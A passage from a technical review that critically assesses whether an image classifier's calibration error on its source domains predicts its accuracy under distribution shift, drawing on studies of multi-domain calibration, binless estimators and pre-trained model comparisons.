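Tao and colleagues found that, among CIFAR-10 networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have lower ECE. The pattern disappeared when they included all 6,466 layouts, probably because of inaccurate networks with low confidence. The same effect might contribute to the opposite signs in the study of 31,000 networks, where source accuracy was much higher on Terra Incognita than on FMoW, but two tasks are too few to test this.

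Tao and colleagues also asked whether an architecture that is well calibrated on one dataset is well calibrated on another. The ranking of architectures by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with the ranking on the small ImageNet, where the correlation was negative for the 1,000 most accurate architectures. The rankings on CIFAR-100 and the small ImageNet agreed somewhat better. Calibration similarly failed to transfer between datasets for eleven vision transformers.

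The two CIFAR sets are separate collections with different classes, although the paper describes them as having the same images. Each architecture was trained from scratch on each dataset, so the comparison does not test distribution shift. It still suggests that calibration isn't a stable property of an architecture, which makes it less plausible that source ECE reflects some general quality that also helps on the target.

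### Measuring calibration without bins

Recent work tries to avoid the upward bias altogether. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses a binned estimator of squared calibration error whose average is zero for a perfectly calibrated network. For other networks, averaging within bins still causes some bias, which shrinks as the number of bins grows.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, remove the bins. In a two-class problem, their rankECE sorts the inputs by the predicted probability $Z$ that the label $Y$ is 1 and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

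$$\widehat{\text{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)}\bigr).$$

Neighbours have nearly the same predicted probability $Z$. If that probability is right, each neighbour's error, $Y - Z$, averages zero, and so does the product of two neighbours' errors. If it is too high, both errors tend to be negative and their product positive. For a network with many classes, one could replace $Z$ with the network's confidence and $Y$ with whether its prediction is right.

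Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error and falls short of it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the miscalibration rises and falls as the predicted probability goes from 0 to 1. Some limit on this variation is unavoidable. No estimator is accurate for every possible network, because miscalibration could alternate so finely between neighbouring probabilities that no finite sample would reveal it. On synthetic data, and on Amazon and Yelp reviews classified by a model as positive or negative, rankECE came closer to the true squared error than the binned estimate did.

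Ranking networks requires a measure with low noise as well as an accurate average. For a perfectly calibrated network with confidence near 0.9 and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.0028. A network that is overconfident by 0.05 at every level has a squared error of 0.0025, so the two networks could easily swap places. A single bin would separate them clearly, because the sampling error of the average gap between confidence and accuracy is only about 0.01. For ranking networks that are overconfident throughout, rankECE would be noisier than ordinary ECE. It could help more with recalibrated networks, which are overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. Chatterjee and Barber did not test it as a ranking signal under distribution shift.

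### Why noise cannot explain the opposite signs

Measurement noise shrinks a correlation but does not change its sign. Source ECE correlated strongly with target accuracy on both Terra Incognita and FMoW, in opposite directions, which could not happen if ECE were mostly noise. An observed correlation of 0.6, for example, requires a reliability of at least 0.36, because the true correlation can't exceed 1.

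Correcting for noise would also move the two tasks' correlations further apart. If the correlations are 0.6 and −0.6 and reliability is 0.7 on both tasks, the corrected values are 0.72 and −0.72, and their average is still zero. The correction would change the overall average only if reliability differed a lot between tasks with positive and negative correlations, for instance because one group had much smaller test sets.

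For test sets of 200 to 1,000 images, the assumptions in the table imply that noise shrinks a task's correlation by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. The reduction could be larger on tasks such as SVIRO, where ECE can vary only slightly, and a moderate correlation there could go unnoticed. NLL does not use bins, and it too added little or nothing to source accuracy as a predictor. Better measurement might therefore make calibration a somewhat stronger signal on particular tasks, but someone with only source data would still not know whether to expect a positive or negative correlation.

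## Calibration on several source domains at once

Having several source domains allows a partial check of whether a network's calibration will hold elsewhere, which is impossible with only one. The best evidence that calibration can help to choose networks comes from this setting. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a classifier that predicts illness. If 85 per cent of the patients given a probability of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95 per cent in another, the features behind that prediction have a different relation to illness in the two hospitals, and perhaps yet another in a third. If 90 per cent are ill in both, the classifier may rely on something more stable.

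Pooling the patients would hide the problem. If each hospital contributes the same number, 90 per cent of the pooled group is ill and the classifier looks perfect. *Multi-domain calibration* therefore requires calibration on each domain separately. For a two-class network $f$ that outputs the probability of class 1, the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = \alpha,\; E = e) = \alpha$$

for every training domain $e$ and every value $\alpha$ that the network outputs there.

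Wald and colleagues connect calibration on all training domains to *invariance*, which requires that an output of $\alpha$ correspond to the same share of class 1 in every training domain, whatever that share is. By definition, a classifier that is calibrated on all the training domains is invariant across them. Their lemma also shows that an invariant classifier can be calibrated on all of them at once by applying a single function to its outputs. For example, if patients with an output of 0.9 are ill 80 per cent of the time in every hospital, the function maps 0.9 to 0.8. Applying the function never increases the mean squared error on any training domain, because the true share is the best single prediction for a group of inputs with the same output.

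Multi-domain calibration requires correctly scaled probabilities and invariance, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same outcome probability in every domain. Recalibration can correct the scale, but a single function applied to all domains cannot remove disagreement between them. This disagreement is therefore a better candidate for ranking networks than ECE on one domain, which temperature scaling can easily change.

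### The linear-Gaussian theorem

The lemma covers only the training domains. To cover new ones, Wald and colleagues assume a simple model of the data. Stable features have the same distribution within each class in every domain, while the distribution of spurious features within a class changes from domain to domain. In lung cancer, for example, signs of infection on a chest X-ray would be stable, and marks that technicians put on the film would be spurious. All features are Gaussian within each class, stable and spurious features are independent given the class, and the class proportions are the same in every domain. The classifier is linear, so it turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

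Suppose there are $d$ spurious features and more than $2d$ training domains in *general position*, a condition that excludes coincidences among their means and variances. By the theorem, any linear classifier calibrated on all these domains gives every spurious feature a weight of zero, so it is also calibrated on every other domain of this kind. Domains whose parameters are drawn from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one.

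The argument is easiest to follow with one stable and one spurious feature. Code the classes as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The stable feature has mean $ym$ and variance $s^2$ everywhere, and the spurious feature has mean $y\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ in domain $i$. With weights $w$ and $v$, the score $z$ is Gaussian within each class, with mean $yM_i$ and variance $V_i$, where

$$M_i = wm + v\mu_i, \qquad V_i = w^2s^2 + v^2\sigma_i^2 .$$

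If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds of class 1 at score $z$ are $2zM_i/V_i$. The classifier outputs one probability for each score, so it can be calibrated everywhere only if $M_i/V_i$ is the same in all domains. That ratio can't be zero unless the classifier is constant, and rescaling both weights makes it 1. Then $M_i = V_i$, which rearranges to

$$v^2\sigma_i^2 - v\mu_i = wm - w^2s^2 .$$

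The right-hand side is the same for every domain, so subtracting the equation for domain 2 from that for domain 1 gives $v^2(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2) = v(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. Then either $v = 0$ or $v = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)/(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)$. With two domains, there is therefore still one way to use the spurious feature. With a third, there is none unless the three points $(\sigma_i^2, \mu_i)$ lie on a sloping line.

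In the example below, $m = s^2 = 1$ and both weights are 1, so the classifier outputs the probability with log-odds $2z$.

| Domain | Spurious mean | Spurious variance | True log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 2 | 2 | 2z | 96% |
| Training domain 2 | 1 | 1 | 2z | 92% |
| Possible third training domain | 1 | 2 | 1.33z | 88% |
| Target | −1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the two training domains but no better than chance on the target. A classifier using only the stable feature would be 84 per cent accurate on every domain. The original classifier is overconfident on the possible third domain, so testing it there would reveal the problem.

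With more spurious features, the same equation holds with vectors and covariance matrices, and if the domains are in general position, only zero weights solve it for all of them. Wald and colleagues prove a similar theorem for regression, in which a calibrated linear model must also give the causal features their correct weights.

The theorem for classifiers does not guarantee accuracy, since a classifier with constant output also puts zero weight on the spurious features. It also requires many domains. Training on three, as DomainBed does with PACS, covers only one spurious feature. The theory assumes linear models and unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues present it more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification.

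### Selecting by average ECE

Among the networks that reach a minimum source accuracy, their selection rule picks the one with the lowest ECE averaged over the training domains. They first recalibrate every candidate and call this step crucial, because a badly scaled network may turn out to be well calibrated afterwards. They have to use one recalibration function for all domains, since separate functions would remove the differences between domains that the rule is meant to detect.

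They tested the rule on Coloured MNIST, where shape alone gives at most 75 per cent accuracy and colour predicts the label well in the training domains but misleads in the target. The pool held 300 small networks, a third trained with ERM, a third with invariant risk minimization and a third with a calibration penalty. The network with the highest source accuracy scored 85.4 per cent on the source domains but 11.0 per cent on the target. With the minimum source accuracy set below 75 per cent, the network with the lowest average ECE scored 65.0 per cent on the target.

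The two-feature example from the theory shows why this works. A network that follows colour is right 90 per cent of the time in one domain and 80 per cent in the other. If it always outputs a confidence of 0.85, its ECE is zero on the pooled data but 0.05 on each domain. A network that follows shape is right 75 per cent of the time in both domains, so it can always output 0.75 and have an ECE of zero on each. Selecting by average ECE therefore favours the shape network, provided that it meets the minimum source accuracy.

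When Wald and colleagues raised the minimum above 75 per cent, target accuracy dropped sharply towards the level reached by selecting on source accuracy alone. They knew where the boundary lay because the label noise in Coloured MNIST is known. Someone with real data would have to give up ten points of source accuracy without knowing whether target accuracy would improve.

In their tests on Coloured MNIST, average ECE also had a linear correlation of −0.92 with target accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the penalty that invariant risk minimization uses in training. The correlation with ECE is very strong, but the benchmark is built so that the networks most accurate on the source are the least accurate on the target, which is close to the best case for a signal that detects disagreement between domains.

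### Post-processing and training on real data

Wald and colleagues also used multi-domain calibration to change networks. Their post-processing method, *robust isotonic regression*, fits a non-decreasing function to a network's outputs to minimise the mean squared error on whichever training domain has the largest error. They compare it with a "naive" version that fits the function to the pooled data.

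Their training method, CLOvE, adds a penalty for miscalibration to the loss. For $m$ examples from one domain, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j),$$

where $r_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is larger for pairs with similar confidence. As in rankECE, the products average out to zero for a calibrated network. CLOvE sums the penalty over domains and keeps the ordinary loss, without which a constant output would be optimal.

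The researchers applied these methods to four datasets from WILDS. Two of them, Camelyon17 and FMoW, appeared in the study of 31,000 networks. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and its domains are the demographic groups the comments mention. In PovertyMap, the task is to estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image. The table shows the results for networks first trained with ERM, averaged over four runs.

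| Dataset and target measure | Original | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy in the unseen hospital (%) | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments, group accuracy (%) | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| PovertyMap, correlation with true wealth | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | – |

Post-processing produced large gains on three datasets, but much of the improvement came from something other than agreement between domains. The naive version, which ignores domains, did as well as the robust one on Camelyon17 and achieved 13 of the 15 points gained on CivilComments. Both tasks have two classes, so a non-decreasing function can change a decision only by moving the cut-off between them. These networks probably had a poorly placed cut-off, which pooled data were enough to correct. Accounting for domains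 clearly helped post-processing only on FMoW. The Camelyon17 figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 14 points across the four original runs.

CLOvE improved on robust regression by a further 7 points on FMoW and 4.5 on Camelyon17. Some of this gain could come from extra training, because CLOvE also retrained the top layers on validation data that the original network had not been trained on, and no control retrained the same layers on the same data without the penalty. With networks first trained by invariant risk minimization, CLOvE was slightly worse than the naive version on CivilComments (68.5 against 69.0 per cent).

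On Camelyon17, networks with lower average ECE on the training hospitals tended to have higher accuracy in the unseen hospital, but the comparison included networks that Wald and colleagues had recalibrated or retrained. Their evidence for using average ECE to choose among networks comes from Coloured MNIST, as none of the WILDS experiments used it for that purpose.

### Later tests

In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*, Liu (2022) tested the signal on synthetic data modelled on the theorem. On each of three datasets, Liu trained 400 small neural networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

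| Dataset | Training domains | Spurious features | Correlation of average ECE with target accuracy | Correlation of source accuracy with target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | −0.84 | 0.37 |
| B | 7 | 5 | −0.64 | 0.37 |
| C | 10 | 7 | −0.70 | 0.31 |

Average ECE was the better signal on all three datasets, and it kept most of its correlation after Liu controlled for source accuracy (−0.82, −0.56 and −0.71). The theorem would require 9, 11 and 15 domains respectively, and none of the datasets has that many. Average ECE can therefore be useful well below the number of domains the theorem requires, at least when only the spurious features vary between domains and they vary randomly, as they did here.

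Real images gave a less favourable result. Wenzel and colleagues measured both ECE and accuracy on the held-out domains of each task. Networks with lower held-out ECE tended to have lower target error on Office-Home but higher target error on DomainNet. Held-out ECE was the best predictor of target ECE, so measuring calibration on more domains does help find networks with trustworthy probabilities. The study has no held-out domain for Camelyon17 or FMoW, where Wald and colleagues reported some of their largest gains, so these links remain untested there.

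This result contradicts the idea that low ECE on several domains is generally a good sign, but it doesn't test the full selection rule. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one domain, whereas Wald's networks were trained on all the domains that the rule uses. Wenzel and colleagues also set no minimum accuracy and don't mention recalibrating the networks, so differences in the scale of the scores may have outweighed the disagreement between domains.

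Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) test the rule more closely in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They did 540 training runs with five algorithms on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and chose among the 51 versions of the network saved during each run. Choosing the version with the lowest average ECE failed badly when they set no minimum accuracy. On Office-Home, this method picked the untrained starting point in 94.4 per cent of runs, and the average target accuracy was 2.55 per cent. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

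They then considered only versions within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy. On PACS, choosing the version with the lowest ECE gave 80.2 per cent target accuracy, against 80.7 for the version with the highest source accuracy and 80.4 for a random eligible version. A rule that combined NLL with a class-wise calibration error did slightly better. On the other two datasets it raised target accuracy by 0.21 points on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.50. Over all three datasets, 14 per cent of runs lost at least one point.

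The same rule did improve the probabilities, lowering target NLL by 0.03 and also reducing target calibration error. Much of the improvement in calibration error disappeared when Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the selected networks. Any signal could help only a little in this study, because each choice was among about four qualifying versions on average, all from the same run. Liu and colleagues also did not recalibrate the candidates before ranking them. Separately trained networks might differ more, as the pool of 300 did on Coloured MNIST.

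*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) tests whether methods designed for invariance achieve it. It measures how much ECE varies between domains, since a network that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere is still invariant. This measure is approximate, because two domains can have the same ECE with errors at different confidence levels. On Coloured MNIST, most of the IRM variants had similar calibration on source and target, while ERM was much worse calibrated on the target. Networks with consistent calibration were usually also well calibrated.

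Consistent calibration across domains did not accompany high target accuracy on RotatedMNIST, PACS and VLCS. The original practical version of invariant risk minimization had the highest average accuracy, 78.1 per cent, but the least consistent calibration, with a variance of 31 against 13 for ERM. A variant that compresses the network's features had a variance of 9 and an accuracy of 76.8 per cent. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training at a point chosen to make target accuracies similar, so the small differences in accuracy are weak evidence about ranking. But they also report a trade-off between target calibration and target accuracy on these datasets. The variance includes the target domain, so it could not be used to rank networks from source data alone.

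### Why the signal weakens on real images

One reason is that domains can disagree even when the classifier relies on a stable feature. Suppose 10 per cent of patients are ill in one hospital and 27 per cent in another, and a symptom is 51 times as common among the ill as among the healthy in both. Of the patients with the symptom, 85 per cent are ill in the first hospital and 95 per cent in the second. These are the figures from the opening example, but here the classifier relies on a stable symptom. The theorem excludes this case by assuming class frequencies are the same in all domains. However, camera traps in different places photograph different mixtures of animals, and average ECE would then penalise networks that use the right features.

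A deep network may also be calibrated on every source domain and still fail on the target, if it can recognise the domain from the style of an image. On Coloured MNIST with a visible marker for each training domain, a network could follow colour and output 0.9 in the first domain and 0.8 in the second. It would be perfectly calibrated on both, with 85 per cent accuracy on the source domains and 10 per cent on the target. This cannot happen in the linear-Gaussian model, because the scores from all domains overlap and each score has one probability. It could happen on PACS, because a network can easily tell photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches apart.

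A network can also be well calibrated but separate the classes poorly, and the untrained networks on Office-Home are an extreme example. On DomainNet, some domains are so unlike the source that every network has low accuracy on them. The networks with the lowest held-out ECE may just be the least confident. This could explain the negative link, though Wenzel and colleagues did not test it. Requiring a minimum accuracy helps avoid the worst choices, but a strict minimum leaves only similar networks to choose from.

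Measuring calibration on each domain also splits the validation data. In the Coloured MNIST example, the signal was a difference of 0.05 in average ECE. With 500 validation images per domain and ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated network with confidences around 0.85 would have an expected ECE of about 0.04 from sampling error alone. Averaging over domains reduces the random variation but not this upward bias. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes ECE as unsuitable for finite samples for this reason, and so for checking calibration on many subpopulations at once. Having too few domains is probably a smaller problem, because the signal worked in Liu's synthetic data with fewer domains than the theorem requires.

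## What comparisons of pre-trained models show

Comparisons of published pre-trained models give the results most favourable to calibration. Among these models, accuracy and calibration on the target domain often improve together. In the study of 31,000 networks, however, source ECE did not predict target accuracy on average. Most of this apparent conflict is explained by differences in the domain on which each study measured calibration and in how varied its models were.

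### Model families on ImageNet

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared families of image classifiers. Each family is one design in several sizes. The families included ViT, MLP-Mixer, CLIP, BiT (residual networks pre-trained on large labelled collections) and SimCLR (residual networks pre-trained without labels). Every model except CLIP was last trained on ImageNet, the source domain. The targets were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, artificially corrupted ImageNet images, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that people classify correctly but an older network did not.

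ViT and MLP-Mixer were highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. The models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated, remained so on the natural shifted datasets. Minderer and colleagues concluded that it is reasonable to hope that good source calibration will carry over to unforeseen shifts. They also found a strong correlation between accuracy and calibration on the shifted data.

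Both findings are weaker evidence for source ECE than they look. The most accurate model is Pareto-optimal however badly calibrated it is, so a stable Pareto set may partly reflect a stable order by accuracy. The correlation comes from plots that pool many shifted datasets, with one point for each model on each dataset. Heavier corruption raises both error and ECE, so differences between datasets alone could produce the trend.

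Within most families, larger models had lower source error but, after temperature scaling, higher source ECE. Under heavy corruption, larger models were better calibrated and their accuracy fell more slowly. Someone who used source ECE to choose a model size within one of these families would therefore tend to pick a small model, which would be less accurate and worse calibrated on the target.

The researchers also asked which of two models a practitioner should prefer when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. Four of their pairs show what is at stake:

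| Better calibrated on ImageNet | More accurate on ImageNet | Difference in error (points) | Difference in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ViT | Larger ViT | 7.6 | 0.007 |
| BiT R50x1 | BiT R152x4 | 8 | 0.009 |
| BiT R101x3, short pre-training | BiT R101x3, long pre-training | 5.6 | 0.009 |
| ViT-B/32 | ResNeXt-WSL 32d | 3 | 0.03 |

They compared each pair by imagining a user who either accepts a prediction and risks a penalty for a mistake, or rejects it for a fixed penalty when confidence is low. The more accurate model incurred a lower penalty in nearly all settings, on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The better calibrated model did better only in a few cases where the user rejected most predictions. They picked pairs in which the more accurate model was worse calibrated, so the table does not show how often that happens. It does show that a model with slightly lower source ECE can be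 several points less accurate.

Among temperature-scaled BiT models that differed in size and pre-training, ECE and error on ImageNet were almost linearly related, but the sign of the relation depended on the number of bins. Adding bins biases ECE upward, and the bias is largest for the less accurate models. A study that pools models of very different accuracy can therefore find a positive or a negative relation from the same predictions.

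### One hundred models on shifted datasets

Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned 100 pre-trained models, ranging from 3 million to 600 million weights, on PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet, VLCS and Camelyon17. This took more than 120,000 GPU hours. For each dataset, they held out one domain as the target and trained on the others. They tried 24 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each model and kept the network with the highest source accuracy.

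Changing the pre-trained model improved target accuracy far more than changing the training algorithm did. The table sets their best model, always a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, beside the DomainBed results for a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50):

| Dataset | ResNet-50, ERM | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best model, ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| Office-Home | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
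| DomainNet | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

Target error and target ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. For a fixed ConvNeXt or ViT architecture, a larger pre-training set also lowered both. An equal-count version of calibration error gave nearly the same values as ECE. On Camelyon17, every model had more than 90 per cent target accuracy and an ECE near zero, so the models differed little on that dataset.

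Several groups of models did not fit the pattern. The four VGG networks, an older convolutional design, have 133 to 144 million weights each, more than ViT-base with 87 million, but did not show the high accuracy and low ECE of other large models. The MLP-Mixer models were also an exception, as the larger one, with 208 million weights, had lower ImageNet accuracy (72.1 per cent) than the smaller one, with 60 million (76.6 per cent).

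EfficientNets had lower target accuracy than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, and worse target calibration. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that these networks overfit ImageNet, because an automated search chose their components to maximise ImageNet validation accuracy. ResNets trained with newer recipes also often did worse on the target after fine-tuning, even though one of these recipes raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1 to 81.2 per cent. In a separate test of three CLIP models without fine-tuning, calibration was worse in models with larger image encoders.

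The study reports ECE only on the target domain, so it can't show whether source ECE would have picked out the best models. Source accuracy would have picked them out. An appendix gives source and target accuracy for seven of the models, averaged over three random seeds, and the rank correlations between the two are 0.86 on PACS, 0.89 on Office-Home, and 0.96 on both DomainNet and VLCS. Seven models are few, but with correlations this high, a second signal could add little.

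Calibration and accuracy could also move in opposite directions when the pre-trained model stayed the same. On PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, stronger weight decay lowered target accuracy, although Naganuma and colleagues say it improved target calibration. On VLCS it improved both. Their claims about calibration are inconsistent, though, because elsewhere in the appendix they say the same plots show no clear trend in ECE.

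They propose that larger models and pre-training sets reduce overconfidence specific to the training domains, and that this improves accuracy under shift. In support, they cite the link between multi-domain calibration and invariance. But they measured ECE on one target domain at a time, which does not test for invariance. They also did not test whether better calibration causes the higher accuracy or only accompanies it.

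According to a theorem in their appendix, ECE approaches zero with infinite data and near-zero cross-entropy loss. This does not close this gap, because the result holds only on the distribution the data came from, and a network with near-zero loss there is also almost always right.

### Newer models that are underconfident

Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration improved together in the models of 2021. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner) later compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three established ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet. The recent models, however, were more accurate and worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2 per cent and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8 per cent and 0.038.

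The older networks in earlier studies were usually overconfident, but these recent ones were underconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. When the inputs shift, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, which widens the gap between them in an overconfident network and narrows it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the established models.

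Two hypothetical networks illustrate how this affects a ranking. Each is either underconfident at every confidence level or overconfident at every level, so its ECE equals the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Source confidence | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Source ECE | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Target accuracy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
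| Target confidence | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Target ECE | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Network B would be chosen on source ECE, but it has lower accuracy on both domains and higher ECE on the target. The table is an illustration, but ConvNeXt and ViT compare in much the same way on ImageNet and its corrupted versions.

Temperature scaling changes the order again, making ConvNeXt better calibrated than ViT on the source data. It lowered ConvNeXt's source ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Minderer and colleagues had seen a related case in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family trained with label smoothing, which replaces certain training labels with slightly less certain ones. These models were underconfident on ImageNet, and their ECE improved under corruption. Minderer and colleagues regarded them as biased towards a particular amount of shift rather than better calibrated in general.

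Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical tasks, using breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated on the source than the transformers. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, error and ECE rose together for all four models. Lower source ECE thus went with higher accuracy on the medical tasks, the opposite of the relation on ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues had found a similar reversal between Terra Incognita and FMoW.

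The comparison cannot show what causes the underconfidence, because the recent models differ from the older ones in architecture, pre-training and regularization, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate these factors. The size of the pre-training set is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ViT and the ConvNeXt in the study were both first trained on versions of ImageNet with more than 20,000 classes.

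### Pre-training as a common cause

Larger pre-training sets and larger models lower target error and, in most of the models above, target ECE, which is enough to make the two correlate. For example, if pre-training scale had a correlation of 0.8 with both target accuracy and target calibration, and nothing else connected them, accuracy and calibration would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 across models with different pre-training. Among networks fine-tuned from one pre-trained model, the correlation would be zero because scale is the same.

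*Source* ECE can benefit from the same common cause only if pre-training also improves calibration on the source. It does, compared with no pre-training. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, which included classifying ordinary photographs, mammograms and tissue slides.

The photographs show animals and everyday objects, and the targets differ from the sources in, for example, location, scanner or staining. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both source and target. A further test showed that the advantage came from pre-training, not from the models' larger size.

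Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pre-trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. Accuracy rose with the amount of data. After temperature scaling, the smaller model's source ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 at the three dataset sizes, and a larger model's was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Varying the number of images while holding the number of training steps fixed had no consistent effect on source ECE. Longer pre-training with a fixed number of images lowered source error but slightly raised source ECE.

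If more pre-training data raises accuracy but leaves source ECE unchanged, source ECE does not reflect the improvement. This reconciles the favourable comparisons with the weak result for source ECE. Scale can produce a strong link between target calibration and target accuracy but almost none between source calibration and target accuracy. Target ECE cannot help in choosing a network because computing it requires target labels.

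Pre-training can change target calibration with little effect on source ECE. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 frozen encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, on satellite and aerial images. Each encoder had a linear classifier trained on top, and the test images were corrupted with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. On clean images, encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 0.034, and those pre-trained on ordinary photographs had 0.038. Under medium cloud, these averages rose to 0.400 and 0.241.

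The ranking of the encoders by ECE did not hold under the shift either. Between clean images and medium cloud, Kendall's coefficient was 0.39 for the ranking by accuracy and 0.07 for the ranking by ECE. About 70 per cent of pairs of encoders therefore kept their order by accuracy, but only about 54 per cent kept their order by ECE, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Under medium sensor noise, the coefficient for accuracy was only 0.05, so accuracy was not a reliable guide to every shift. With 16 encoders, each of these figures is imprecise, but agreement with the clean ranking weakened as all three kinds of corruption grew stronger.

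Lehmann and colleagues did not report the correlation between clean ECE and accuracy under shift, which a selector needs. Their averages on clean images are discouraging, because ECE barely separated a baseline with random, unlearned filters (ECE 0.039, accuracy 74 per cent) from the encoders pre-trained on photographs (ECE 0.038, accuracy 84 per cent).

### Different families and similar candidates

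The range of models in a comparison also affects the size of its correlations. Minderer and colleagues compared designs as far apart as AlexNet and ViT, whereas someone choosing a network often has candidates that share an architecture and differ in learning rate or random seed. If a measure varies less among the candidates than in the wider pool, its correlation with accuracy shrinks. For a linear relation with the same scatter throughout,

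$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the wide pool and $u$ is the spread of the measure among the candidates as a fraction of its spread in the wide pool. With $r = 0.8$ and $u = 0.25$, $r'$ is 0.32.

In Naganuma and colleagues' results on PACS, average target accuracy ranged from 82.8 per cent for ResNet-50 to 93.5 per cent for ConvNeXt-base, while the standard deviation across three seeds was between 0.1 and 1.3 points for each of the seven models. A signal that separates ResNet-50 from ConvNeXt may therefore be useless for separating two runs of ConvNeXt.

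The shrinkage affects source accuracy as much as calibration, so it does not by itself explain why source accuracy did better in the study of 31,000 networks. Because of the shrinkage, though, a strong correlation across published models can't be used to predict how well the same measure will perform within a hyperparameter search.

### The missing experiment

Measuring how much of any link between source ECE and target accuracy comes from pre-training would require varying only the pre-training. A researcher could pre-train one architecture at one size on nested subsets of a single collection, say 1, 10 and 100 million images, with the same number of steps and several seeds for each subset. They would then fine-tune every model on the same source domains with the same grid of settings, and record each fine-tuned network's source accuracy, source ECE before and after temperature scaling,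 and accuracy on several targets.

The analysis would compare the correlation between source ECE and target accuracy within each pre-training size to the correlation across all sizes. If the correlation were strong across sizes but near zero within them, source ECE would only reflect the amount of pre-training, which a practitioner can usually look up. If it remained within sizes after adjustment for source accuracy, source ECE would provide information about the individual network.

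Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The controlled BiT runs come closest because they varied only the number of pre-training images, but Minderer and colleagues reported error and ECE for these runs only on ImageNet. Naganuma and colleagues compared the same architectures with different pre-training sets but reported ECE only on the target. In August 2026, Lehmann and colleagues still listed a study that fixes architecture and capacity and varies only the pre-training data as future work, although they were concerned with calibration under shift, not with choosing a network.

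Published data could give a partial answer with less work. Minderer and colleagues released their measurements for 180 models on 79 datasets, including ImageNet. Anyone could use them to compute the rank correlation between ImageNet ECE and accuracy on each shifted set, with and without adjustment for ImageNet accuracy. This would test source ECE directly on the kind of pool of models in which calibration looks most promising, though it would not isolate the effect of pre-training.

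### Text models

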